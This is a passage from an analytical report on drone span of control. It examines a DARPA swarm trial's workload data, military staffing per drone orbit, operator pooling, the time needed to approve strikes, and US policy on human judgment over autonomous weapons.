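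Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload. That is 3.1 percent, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The paper reports 3.2 percent, apparently because its authors divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.

Adams and colleagues also write that the commanders frequently crossed the overload threshold. The two statements are compatible because the periods of overload were short. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and on busy days the estimates repeatedly rose above the threshold and fell back, but no period of overload lasted longer than four minutes and 15 seconds.

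The average over all shifts also does not show when the overload occurred. More than half of it fell in two shifts, on 16 and 17 November. The distinguished visitors came on 16 November, when the team aimed to launch everything immediately and keep as much as possible moving for half an hour. While the visitors watched, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload. That figure is a better guide than 3 percent to the demands of keeping a whole swarm busy, although an audience also adds stress. The commander rated stress at the maximum about 15 minutes before the start.

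That day's longest overload came after most of the visitors had left. The commander spent more than three and a half minutes trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which the simulated enemy had disabled and which drones needed new batteries. The pilots in the FleetScape study had the same difficulty.

Workload did not simply rise with the number of vehicles, as a comparison of five shifts shows.

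| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00, in the hotel | First | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 14th, morning | First | Up to 93 physical, up to 118 simulated | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
| 16th, morning | Second | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17th, 12:00 | Second | 81 physical, up to 125 simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
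| 18th, 13:30 | Both, sensors on the first | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 (0%) |

The first commander had the highest overload rate of the exercise while controlling 26 simulated vehicles in a conference room, and one of the lowest three days later with a fleet several times that size. The longest overload came on 17 November, while the second commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles through a system that kept failing. Adams and colleagues conclude that workload depended on the commander's tasks, and these shifts support this conclusion. People were tired by writing new tactics, picking out vehicles, answering colleagues' questions and dealing with faults.

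The exact percentages are less reliable because the algorithm lacked much of its input. No eye tracker fit under the headset, so instead of measuring visual workload, the researchers used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That estimate could not rise when ninety vehicles crowded the display, even though the first commander considered vision the largest part of the job. Speech data was missing for several shifts, including those in the hotel. The noise meter kept cutting out, and the team replaced its missing readings with random values around the average.

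At least one error probably raised the workload estimates rather than lowering them. Stress increases heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm partly counted as physical effort, so it probably overstated the load on the visitors' day. The commanders' own ratings were usually lower than the estimates. The true share of overload could be above or below 3 percent, but the timing of the peaks is more believable because they coincide with events in the logs and the experimenter's notes.

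A more basic problem with using workload to establish how many vehicles a person can control is that fan-out requires the vehicles to perform acceptably, and a commander can be comfortable while most of the swarm does nothing. CCAST's ground robots stopped after finishing a task and stayed put until somebody gave them another. Adams and colleagues did not report how long vehicles waited for orders or any mission score, such as the share of targets found, so they established a span of control without showing how well the swarm performed at that size.

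### What made the mission easier, and what made it harder

Both commanders had helped develop CCAST since 2017 and spent three to eight hours a week using its interface. Adams and colleagues say they had to use team members because of the cost, the safety risk and the unfinished technology. That is reasonable for a first trial, but a soldier with a few weeks' training would probably do worse, and nobody at the exercise tested by how much.

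The robots also had very little to interpret. DARPA's partners had put up 1,901 printed tags, similar to the square codes on parcels, around the town to represent enemy fighters, civilians, bombs and clues. A robot identified what it had found by reading the tag's number and looking it up in a list. The robots "fired" by Bluetooth, and a tag could disable them in the same way. The tags removed most of the identification work that falls to a Reaper's sensor operator. Adams and colleagues chose not to give the commander live video, because in earlier exercises the pictures had been poor and the network could carry few of them.

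The researchers explain that the tags let the teams concentrate on making the swarm bigger, and that real image recognition would make mistakes that might add to the commander's work by an unknown amount. They expect that even a few live video feeds would add to it. So the trial leaves open whether one person could command a hundred vehicles while regularly having to judge whether a man is holding a rifle or a shovel.

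The commanders wearing the headset also had help deciding what the swarm should do. A team member told them which plans and tactics to issue, such as inspecting a certain building in the north-west corner, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. The commanders still had to turn these instructions into orders the swarm could carry out, and they reacted to much of what it found.

The interface's designers assumed that the commander would be near the fighting and have a fast, reliable data link. The vehicles had a weaker link, over a mobile-phone network that needed a clear line of sight to its base station. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) notes that buildings and trees could cut them off. Robots inside a building had no contact. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and the first commander described giving orders under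 those conditions as "flying blind".

On 17 November the network needed repeated restarts, and every vehicle had to be restarted each time. The commander could not launch the main physical swarm until 13:31, 29 minutes before the shift ended. Almost immediately, some of the older drones began falling out of the sky, probably because of the wind, and the commander tried to recall the rest of that model.

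Adams and colleagues answer doubts about the trial by pointing to the conditions in the field. Participants in a laboratory study usually spend half an hour in a quiet room. The CCAST team worked at the site for an average of 13.5 hours a day, seven days a week, out of an unheated tent. The commanders kept their hand controllers inside their clothes so the cold would not stop the devices from working. They sometimes commanded for more than three hours without a break and, according to the researchers, still completed their missions.

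The field trial is good evidence against the objection that the result comes only from simulation. Its system moved dozens of real robots around a town in bad weather, which none of the simulated drones in the earlier experiments had to face. The trial is weaker evidence against the objection about the tags, because operating in cold and wind does not test the work of deciding what a camera is looking at. It is also unclear what completing the mission meant on a day like 17 November.

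### Everyone else at Fort Campbell

The commander also had help from people who kept the swarm going. Drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and CCAST team members changed them by hand. If the 81 drones of 16 November had flown continuously on 15-minute batteries, the crew would have had to make 324 changes an hour. Other people stood around the town as safety spotters, ran the dispatcher and the network, or laid out the vehicles before each shift. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" drones that the enemy had disabled. That last job existed only because of the rules of the exercise, and the safety spotters might also be unnecessary in war, but the batteries would still need changing.

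Adams and colleagues do not say how many people this took. Taranta and colleagues do, for the Northrop Grumman swarm:

- a commander, who set the objectives and changed the plan as the mission went on but did not give orders to the swarm
- an operator, who turned the plan into tactics and sent them to the vehicles
- a health engineer, who watched the network and dealt with faulty robots from a distance
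- a field operations officer, who organized launch, recovery, repairs and safety
- eight or nine field support staff
- a network engineer from the company that supplied the radios.

That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 12 to 13 vehicles per person. The count excludes the government staff who set up the scenario. It also covers missions of three and a half hours, with no relief shifts. The team had brought 274 vehicles to keep 174 in use.

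Even at the command post, the ratio of 174 vehicles to one person counts only the operator. The commander and the health engineer sat on the same roof and did work that a lone operator would have had to do. Counting all three gives 58 vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues say they settled on these roles over several exercises by finding out how much responsibility one person could handle without being overloaded.

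Timothy Chung, who managed OFFSET for DARPA, wanted a single operator working next to a swarm commander. He said in the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* that he did not want 100 to 250 soldiers or marines with joysticks.

Taranta and colleagues expect the field support to shrink as the hardware improves. At Fort Campbell, they tested one way to reduce it, a trailer from Sentien Robotics that stored and charged drones and moved them to and from the roof for take-off and landing. It did all this without anyone handling the aircraft. But it had only two launch pads, so it was better suited to keeping a few drones in steady rotation than to a mass launch, when a swarm needs the most people.

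Twelve or thirteen vehicles per person is less than a tenth of 174, but still far more than armed forces manage with one or two people controlling each aircraft. The Fort Campbell trial is good evidence that one trained person can give orders to more than a hundred small robots if the software can be trusted to choose among them and recognizes what they find, although an army repeating the exercise would need to send a dozen other people as well.

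## Shifts, maintenance, communications and image analysis

At Fort Campbell, one operator's swarm of 174 vehicles needed about a dozen other people and worked for only three and a half hours at a time. An armed force needs far more people to keep a large drone over one region day and night. This suggests that most of the gap between experiments and military staffing exists because fan-out includes only the people at the controls at one moment, while a force has to staff the whole operation.

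### How many people it takes to fill one seat

The number of people needed to keep one seat filled around the clock is its shift factor. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40, the seat needs at least 168/40 = 4.2 people. Leave, illness and training raise the number. If they take six hours out of each person's average week, 34 are left and the seat needs 4.9 people. A shift factor of four or five is therefore about the lowest possible.

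That minimum assumes that people spend all their remaining hours at the controls. Under the US Air Force's standard of ten crews per orbit, each crew flies an average of only 16.8 hours a week. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) explains that the ratio also has to cover leave, days off, administrative duties and professional education. Norton was an Air Force lieutenant colonel writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon.

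The Air Force first based the figure of ten on the experience of squadron commanders rather than on a calculation like this one, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014). The Office of the Secretary of Defense worried that ten was too high, so the Air Force carried out a study in 2008, which recommended nine. The Air Force kept ten anyway. The study had left out launching and recovering the aircraft, flight-safety evaluations and the commander's support staff, and Air Force officials told GAO that even ten was probably too low.

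In practice the ratio varied between 7 and 8.5 crews per orbit, and officials said it had sometimes dropped to 6. At that level each crew flew 28 hours a week on average, which left little time for anything else. In fiscal year 2013, one unit flew about 19,600 hours of combat missions and about 940 hours of training. Pilots in all ten of GAO's focus groups said they had limited opportunities for professional development.

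The Air Force later decided to protect some of that time. GAO's *Air Force Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Aircrew Staffing and Support* (2020) describes a January 2017 policy under which a unit either flies combat missions or trains, but not both at once. The service planned to apply the policy fully in fiscal year 2024 and to create a new wing for it. Such a policy raises the shift factor. If we assume, for illustration, that units spend a third of their time away from combat, a force that needs ten crews per orbit in combat would have to employ fifteen.

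Travel time increases the number of crews needed, because a replacement drone has to set off before the one on station can leave. If a flight lasts F hours and the journey takes t hours each way, keeping one drone on station takes an average of F/(F − 2t) aircraft in the air. A 16-hour flight with an hour's travel each way spends 14 hours on station, so the average is 16/14, or 1.14 aircraft. *Consolidating the Revolution* (Deptula, 2017) uses the same proportion, with seven aircraft constantly in transit for every 50 orbits. At ten pilots for each aircraft in the air, those seven add 70 pilots to the 500 who cover the orbits. If the base were three hours away, the average would rise from 1.14 aircraft to 1.6.

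Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was dean of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, adds the transit pilots separately. GAO counts travel time as part of the patrol, so its ten crews also cover the journeys, but one patrol may not be enough to watch a distant place all day. A planner who uses the ratio of ten crews per patrol therefore has to check whether it includes travel.

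Confusing an orbit with an aircraft also makes drones look more wasteful than they are. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*, Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, who ran the Air Force's training command, complains that flying one uncrewed aircraft takes ten people, compared with 1.5 per aircraft in a crewed squadron. But the crewed squadron does not keep each aircraft crewed 24 hours a day. Norton suggests treating the ten pilots and ten sensor operators as one large crew. An AC-130H gunship carries 14 people and an E-8C radar aircraft carries 21 to 34, and neither provides a round-the-clock presence.

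### A formula for people per orbit

The shift factor can be combined with fan-out to estimate total staffing:

People per orbit = (seat crew × shift factor ÷ fan-out) + support tail

The seat crew is the number of people at the controls at one moment. Suppose, for illustration, that an orbit has two seats, a shift factor of 5 and a tail of 150 people. With one aircraft per crew, the orbit needs 2 × 5 + 150 = 160 people. If each crew can fly four aircraft, the orbit needs 10/4 + 150 = 152.5 people, a saving of less than 5 percent. Even with a fan-out of 100, it needs 150.1 people, because better control software can save at most the ten people who take turns in the seats.

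Documented figures can replace the assumed ones. Deptula gives a breakdown for an orbit of Predators or Reapers:

| Group | People | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Mission control | 54 | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 10 mission coordinators, 8 maintainers, 16 leaders and administrators |
| Launch and recovery | 61 | 4 pilots, 4 sensor operators, 55 maintainers |
| Analysis | 95 | 30 video analysts, 12 signals intelligence staff, 16 weapons and tactics staff, 14 maintainers, 23 leaders and administrators |

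The three groups add up to 210, which Deptula rounds to about 200. The launch and recovery entries add up to 63, but Deptula gives the total as 61. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) has the same figures for each job, so they were at least two years old when Deptula used them. The match is therefore not independent confirmation of the figures.

Other counts differ, partly because they cover different people. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a July 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, says 170 people per patrol was not uncommon. In 2021, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) listed 108, with 49 in mission control and 59 in launch and recovery, but left out the analysts. For the Global Hawk, Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an Air Force spokesman's figure of around 260.

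The next table applies the formula to these totals. It assumes two seats per aircraft and takes its shift factors from the crew ratios that the Air Force used, which were 10 for the Predator and Reaper and 15 for the Global Hawk.

| Source | People per orbit, one aircraft per crew | People per orbit, four aircraft per crew | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deptula, Predator or Reaper | 210 | 195 | 7.1% |
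| Defense Science Board | 170 | 155 | 8.8% |
| CSIS, Predator or Reaper, no analysts | 108 | 93 | 13.9% |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine, Global Hawk | 260 | 237.5 | 8.7% |

The savings are larger than in the invented example because the Air Force needs ten or fifteen people per seat instead of five. If the mission coordinator also looked after four aircraft at once, the saving on Deptula's total would rise from 7.1 to 10.7 percent.

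The formula also leaves out people who train and manage the pilots. GAO reports that in 2013 the Air Force calculated it needed between 1,600 and 1,650 pilots to sustain 65 patrols. That is about 25 per patrol, more than twice the usual crew ratio, because the total includes instructors, commanders and headquarters staff. If each patrol also required 25 sensor operators, and all these posts shrank in proportion to the crews, a fan-out of four would save about 16 percent of the enlarged total. This estimate is generous, because a headquarters would not lose three-quarters of its pilots when crews started flying four aircraft.

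A force that wanted more coverage instead of fewer people would gain equally little. By Deptula's figures, 10,500 people can staff 50 orbits, and the same number could staff almost 54 if every crew flew four aircraft.

Multi-aircraft control is the US Air Force's name for one pilot or crew flying several large drones at once. Claims about it often sound more impressive because they count only pilots. Deptula projects that having each crew cover two orbits would cut the pilots needed for 50 orbits from 570 to 250, which he presents as a manpower saving of 56 percent. That figure is correct for pilots, but the 320 no longer needed are about 3 percent of the 10,500 people who staff 50 orbits, or 6 percent if the same number of sensor operators leave with them.

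He also describes a version in which software flies half of the orbits and 25 pilots monitor them. With a shift factor of ten pilots per seat, only two or three of the 25 would be on duty at any moment, so each would have to watch about ten aircraft. That is the most that Xu and colleagues thought practical for building inspections.

### What makes the support tail grow

Launch and recovery crews exist because of a delay in the satellite link. CSIS calculates that a signal takes about 540 milliseconds to travel to the aircraft through a high-orbit satellite and back. That is too long for a pilot in the United States to land the aircraft by hand, so another crew at the airfield controls take-off and landing over a direct radio link. CSIS counts three pilots and three sensor operators per orbit for this work, while Deptula counts four of each.

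One of these airfield crews stays on standby throughout the mission in case the drone has to return early. CSIS points out that keeping one aircraft on station therefore requires at least four people on duty, two pilots and two sensor operators, instead of the two usually counted. The number depends on how many airfields a force uses and how often its aircraft take off and land. Longer flights reduce the workload, but a crew must still be on standby.

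Automatic take-off and landing could remove this crew without changing how many aircraft anyone supervises in flight. The US Army already had it on its Gray Eagle drones in 2021, when CSIS described the Air Force as slower to adopt it. The Defense Science Board thought that automating take-off and landing could cut the Predator's operating costs by 30 percent. Removing the crew could not save that much by itself, since the eight people at the airfield controls are about 4 percent of the people in Deptula's breakdown.

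Maintenance employs more people than any other job. Deptula's breakdown includes 77 maintainers across the three groups. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, which reproduces the Defense Science Board's staffing charts, gives 76 for a Predator patrol and 108 for a Global Hawk patrol. The Predator figure is so close to Deptula's that the two may share a source. Of Deptula's 77 maintainers, 55 work on the aircraft at the airfield. An orbit needs about four aircraft, three overseas and one at a US base for training, according to GAO.

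This work depends mainly on how many aircraft a force has and how much it flies them. But CSIS found that personnel costs were largely fixed regardless of flying hours, presumably because a base needs mechanics on hand whether its aircraft fly for ten hours or twenty. Assigning more aircraft to each crew has little effect on the work or its staffing. Four drones need the same engine checks whether one crew or four crews fly them. Automation that reduced the checks would lower the number of people needed even if every aircraft kept its own crew.

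A count of uniformed staff can also miss mechanics who work for contractors. Norton says that maintenance at deployed bases was the Air Force's most common use of contractors in its drone programme. Using contractors makes staff totals from different years and agencies hard to compare, but it does not change the work the aircraft need.

None of these breakdowns lists communications staff separately. Deptula's figures include eight maintainers in mission control and 14 with the analysts. Neither group has aircraft to repair, so they presumably look after the ground stations, computers and data links. These 22 people slightly outnumber the 20 pilots and sensor operators in mission control. More ground stations and links should require more maintainers. A crew that flew four aircraft from one console would need fewer ground stations, but each aircraft would still need its own connection.

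Analysts' workload depends instead on how much the sensors collect. The Defense Science Board reports that data from the Predator increased the number of analysts needed by 30 percent, although only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Time gives 52 analysts for a Predator patrol and 96 for a Global Hawk patrol, but the spokesman quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine put the Global Hawk's imagery analysts at about 160. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, and may come from different dates or different definitions of an analyst.

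One aircraft can also supply several video feeds. Deptula argues that the Air Force should measure what its drones deliver instead of counting orbits, and he favours wide-area sensors that can watch many spots at once. With those sensors, the demand for analysts could multiply while the number of aircraft and pilots stayed the same.

CSIS objects to counting analysts as part of the cost of a drone, because the same camera on a crewed aircraft, flown for the same hours, would create the same amount of analysis. The objection is fair when comparing crewed aircraft with drones, but the analysts still count toward the total. It also supports the view that changing the number of pilots would leave most of the work untouched. Software that reduced Deptula's 95 analysis staff by a quarter would release about 24 people, more than the 20 released by removing every pilot and sensor operator from mission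 control.

The large number of support staff also seems to result partly from haste. The Defense Science Board says planners had expected about 20 reconnaissance orbits, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. According to the board, as quoted in Time, developers had built the early systems to demonstrate remote control and had given little thought to which tasks a computer could take over. When the aircraft proved unreliable in new uses, the armed forces added people to work around the problems. Later designs might need fewer people, although much of the improvement would come from aircraft that report their own faults and software that sorts images.

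### Sharing operators across a fleet

In the fan-out equations, each operator has a fixed set of drones. *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)* (Bush, 2015) examines pooling, in which operators serve whichever aircraft needs them. Bush worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre mainly serving the US military. He used queueing theory to compare a shared pool of operator teams with teams that keep the same aircraft permanently, and found that the pool performed better. He also proposed a more general definition of fan-out that does not assume fixed assignments.

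Pooling shortens waits for the same reason that one shared line at a bank is faster than a separate line for each clerk. With fixed assignments, one operator may have three drones waiting while a colleague has nothing to do. In the running example, if three operators have six drones each, a drone waits an average of 38 seconds before getting its 60 seconds of help. If the three share all 18 drones, the same kind of queueing calculation gives an average wait of 8 seconds.

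The second figure assumes that an operator can take over an unfamiliar drone as quickly as a familiar one. Olsen and Wood's account of interaction time makes that doubtful, because part of that time is spent recalling what the machine was doing. If each takeover adds 15 seconds, the shared drones wait 18 seconds and need 75 seconds of help, for a total of 93 seconds, compared with 98 under the fixed arrangement. The added time would therefore cancel most of the benefit of sharing.

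Bush's result comes from a mathematical model, so it does not show how long real crews would need to take over each other's aircraft. A drone on a long, straight transit flight should be easy to hand over, but one that has been following the same car for three hours may not be, because the crew has to tell the next crew who got in and where the car stopped.

The US Air Force already pools its crews in a slower way. GAO notes that because mission crews work through satellite links, the service can reassign them to another region without relocating them, and it can use another launch site if bad weather closes one. Deptula's plan for multi-aircraft control would take this further by having each ground station handle two orbits and one aircraft in transit, which would eliminate the 70 separate transit pilots.

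Norton instead proposes having government civilians fly the transit flights. He estimates that this would save the Air Force $68.3 million over the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, and that using some civilians in launch and recovery would save another $25.65 million. These savings come from employing cheaper people to do the same jobs, which does not raise anyone's fan-out.

Civil aviation is also working on pooling. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* describes a NASA-sponsored working group that used to call itself the m:N group, for m operators and N aircraft. Aptima, a contractor, leads the group. One of the group's early aims was to find the smallest number of people who could safely oversee a growing fleet.

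Pooling makes the staffing formula less exact, because the number of operators no longer has to rise with each added aircraft. But it cannot change the result much for a large drone, because even a perfect pool would save only some of the people who take turns at the controls, and the aircraft would need as many mechanics as before.

### Two people still sit at the controls

The accounting explanation can explain totals of 170 or 210 people per orbit, but not why a Reaper has two people at its controls. The shift factor determines how many people take turns in each seat, not the number of seats. If ten pilots and ten sensor operators work one pair at a time, two people are still controlling one aircraft. The staffing formula cannot explain that ratio either, because the user has to supply the seat crew and the fan-out as inputs.

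The Air Force was short of operators in particular, so it had a reason to change the crew even if doing so would save few people overall. GAO found that requirements for drone pilots had risen by 76 percent since fiscal year 2013, while those for fighter pilots had stayed about the same. The small savings do somewhat weaken the case for changing the crew. Someone who wanted to cut total staff by a third would start with the maintainers and analysts, because there are too few operators to make up that many cuts.

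The 320 pilots that Deptula projected saving would have covered nearly all of the 332-pilot shortage that GAO reported for September 2019. Saving 3 percent of the people involved can therefore matter a great deal if they are the hardest to find. CSIS calls operators the most expensive part of the workforce and the part that most limits growth, and recommends having one operator control several aircraft where possible.

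Support work is a less convincing explanation for small drones, because most of them need little of it. A one-way attack drone needs no recovery crew and no repairs between flights. It also doesn't have to provide continuous coverage of an area, so nobody has to relieve its operator in the middle of a mission. Suppose that each drone needs one operator and one assistant to prepare and launch it. If one operator could control four drones (a fan-out of four), the number of people per drone would fall from 2 to 1.25, a saving of 37.5 percent. If the assistant could also prepare four drones in turn, the saving would be 75 percent.

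These figures are invented, and real units also need people to assemble drones, fit explosives and deliver replacements. But an army that uses one-way drones should still gain far more than an air force with Reapers from having each operator control more aircraft. It would also have fewer operators to train, which takes three to four weeks each for traditional remotely piloted weapons, according to Drake's commentary for RUSI. If the number of support staff were what kept the ratio of drones to operators low, the ratio should rise first for cheap drones, yet most of those in Ukraine still have one operator each.

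Small reconnaissance drones raise the same difficulty. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that even drones soldiers could carry and launch themselves often had two operators, one to fly the aircraft and one to watch the video. The board thought existing software could let one part-time operator look after several drones instead.

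## Time spent approving strikes

Shifts and maintenance explain most of the staff a Reaper needs, but not the two people at its controls, who may be there because of the weapons. A strike can take a crew's full attention for a long time and need the consent of several people elsewhere, and the crew can't look after a second aircraft during it. If this is the reason, experiments that make the decision to fire quick, such as the one that gave operators 30 seconds to veto the software's shot, would overestimate how many aircraft one operator can control on armed missions.

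### From finding a target to assessing the damage

US doctrine has long divided an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table divides the attack slightly differently to separate the checks and approvals that come before a weapon is released. It is only a general outline, because each operation has its own rules of engagement, which determine who may approve a strike, and one person may fill several roles.

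| Step | Who acts | What the drone crew does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Intelligence staff, troops on the ground or the crew | Searches with the camera or flies to a reported location |
| Identify | The crew and analysts watching the same video | Keeps the camera on the person or vehicle, and changes the angle on request |
| Check for civilians | The crew and the analysts | Watches doors and roads, and counts who arrives and leaves |
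| Estimate collateral damage (likely harm to civilians and their property) | A trained specialist on the commander's staff | Keeps watching, and reports anything that would change the estimate |
| Obtain legal advice | A military lawyer, who advises the commander | Keeps the target in view |
| Obtain approval | The commander with authority over the strike | Prepares the weapon and moves the aircraft into position |
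| Release | The pilot, who fires, and the sensor operator, who guides the weapon | Works on nothing else until impact |
| Assess | The crew and the analysts | Films the site, looks for casualties and prepares for a second strike if ordered |

The approval process takes the crew less time when the target is a building the force has known about for weeks. Staff can estimate the damage and consult a lawyer before take-off, so the crew only has to check that nothing has changed.

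The current US rules may differ in detail. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and that the latest public edition dates from 2018. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm, which could lengthen the checks. A new chapter on AI predicts a shorter time between spotting a target and firing at it.

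### Why the crew cannot look away

A specialist, a lawyer and a commander carry out three of the eight steps, but the crew stays busy throughout because the approval depends on what the camera shows. If the commander asks whether a child has entered the house since the last count, a crew that spent the past five minutes on another aircraft can't answer and may have to start the count again. The drone's neglect time is therefore close to zero from identification to assessment, however well its autopilot flies, and the fan-out equation gives one aircraft per operator. Releasing the weapon is also a reason to have a second crew member, since one person handles the aircraft while the other keeps the weapon on target.

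Operators can't easily speed up the work of identifying a target. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a street where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, argues that people must keep making the lethal decisions in close ground combat because software can match patterns but can't judge intent. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is less to misidentify. His argument supports assigning few drones to each operator when the drones hunt fighters among civilians, but does little to support the same limit for drones that attack ships.

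Ramos's own mistake also suggests that adding people to a decision does not always make it safer. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. People who share the same false belief can take time to agree and still miss the error. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome. Such software could speed up identification and still leave the decision to a person.

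### Six decisions an hour

If each target takes ten minutes of one operator's attention, that operator can handle at most 60/10 = 6 targets an hour, whether six drones are airborne or six hundred. This is a limit on strikes, and how many drones it allows depends on how often each one finds a target:

Drones per operator = average time between targets for each drone ÷ operator's time per target

The table gives the result for two assumed decision times.

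| Each drone finds a target every | Drones per operator at 10 minutes per target | Drones per operator at 2 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 15 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 30 |
| 5 hours | 30 | 150 |

The calculation uses the original fan-out equation with strike decisions as the only work, so it also gives an upper limit. If targets appear at random, at an average of three an hour, and each decision takes exactly ten minutes, a target waits an average of five minutes before the operator turns to it. At five an hour, the average wait rises to 25 minutes, during which a car could travel a long way. The 70 percent ceiling on workload that Cummings and Mitchell mention would reduce the limit from six decisions an hour to about four.

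The limit matters most in a heavy battle, where every drone keeps finding targets. On a patrol where each drone finds a target every five hours, one operator could still serve 30 drones if each decision took ten minutes. The operator would be limited to one drone only if the crew spent the full five hours on each target. This does happen when a crew follows one person all day before a strike, but most of that time goes to surveillance and very little to approval.

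### When approval leaves the operator free

A ten-minute strike approval can occupy the operator for less than ten minutes. In the running example, a drone flies unattended for 600 seconds and then needs help. Suppose the help is a strike decision that takes another 600 seconds. If the operator has to work on the decision throughout, interaction time is 600 seconds and fan-out is 600/600 + 1 = 2.

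Now suppose the operator works for only 120 of those seconds and spends the other 480 waiting for the lawyer and the commander. If the drone can circle and keep its camera on the target by itself, the operator can help other drones during the wait. Each drone then flies without the operator for 600 + 480 = 1,080 seconds per cycle, and fan-out is 1,080/120 + 1 = 10. The operator can handle five times as many drones, even though the approval takes just as long.

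If the drone loses the target whenever the operator looks away, the wait for approval no longer counts as neglect time, and fan-out falls back to 2 even though the operator is only watching. Reliable automatic tracking could therefore raise fan-out more than faster legal review would, but the operator would still have to notice when a bus pulls up beside the target.

Slow approval can also limit the number of strikes even when it takes none of the crews' time. Suppose a crew needs ten minutes to prepare each strike and the commander needs five to approve it. Two crews can then prepare 12 strikes an hour, which is the most the commander can approve. A third crew would add no strikes, and neither would software that lets each crew handle more aircraft. The force would gain little firepower from assigning more aircraft to each crew, but it could use fewer crews.

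Software that finds targets faster could make this bottleneck worse. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer promised a network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster and keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. If the network doubles the number of proposed targets and a person still spends ten minutes on each, the queue grows and the number of decisions stays at six an hour. To raise that number, the software would also have to reduce the time each decision takes.

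Strikes take up a small part of most patrols, so a force could also keep separate crews for them. If each of 20 drones spends half an hour in every 20 hours on a strike, or 2.5 percent of the time, and the strikes occur independently, more than two will be under way at once only 1.3 percent of the time. Two strike crews could serve all 20 drones, and a few other operators could supervise the rest of the patrols. Some crews of Ukrainian bomber drones work in a similar way, connecting to the aircraft only for the strike.

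The independence assumption is doubtful because a ground attack can produce ten targets within 15 minutes. Like any shared pool, the arrangement also has a handover problem, so it is better suited to striking a bridge than a man whom a crew has followed all morning.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*), does not require an operator for each armed drone or set any other ratio of operators to vehicles. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment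 varies with the weapon and the situation.

The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon by what the operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and attack targets itself, while an operator watches and can stop it.
- An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets with no further human action after someone activates it.

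All three are open to the US armed forces. Some autonomous and semi-autonomous systems need an extra review, in which three senior officials approve the weapon before formal development and three approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. These approvals cover a type of weapon, so they may delay its fielding by years but take none of the operator's time during a strike.

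The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers remotely operated armed platforms, so it applies to the Reaper. It does not cover unarmed aircraft, and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

The directive could still lower the ratio indirectly. Testers have to establish that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and that trained operators can readily understand its controls. They might conclude that a person with 50 armed drones can't exercise appropriate judgment over all of them. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. If ten drones reach their time limit together and each needs a minute of the operator's attention, the last one waits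 nine minutes.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service still listed the 2023 version as the latest in March 2026. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the update as pending before that deadline, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it. The memorandum does not itself change the wording on human judgment or set a staffing ratio.

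Pentagon officials describe current practice more strictly than the directive does. One told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Yet CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the directive's 2012 version never used the phrase "human in the loop". A chapter of the revised targeting doctrine describes possible future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then supervise several attacks instead of approving each one, though the chapter does not authorize any particular weapon.

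Allied standards are similarly open to interpretation. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but neither phrase specifies how many drones a commander should give an operator.

### One approval for a group or an area

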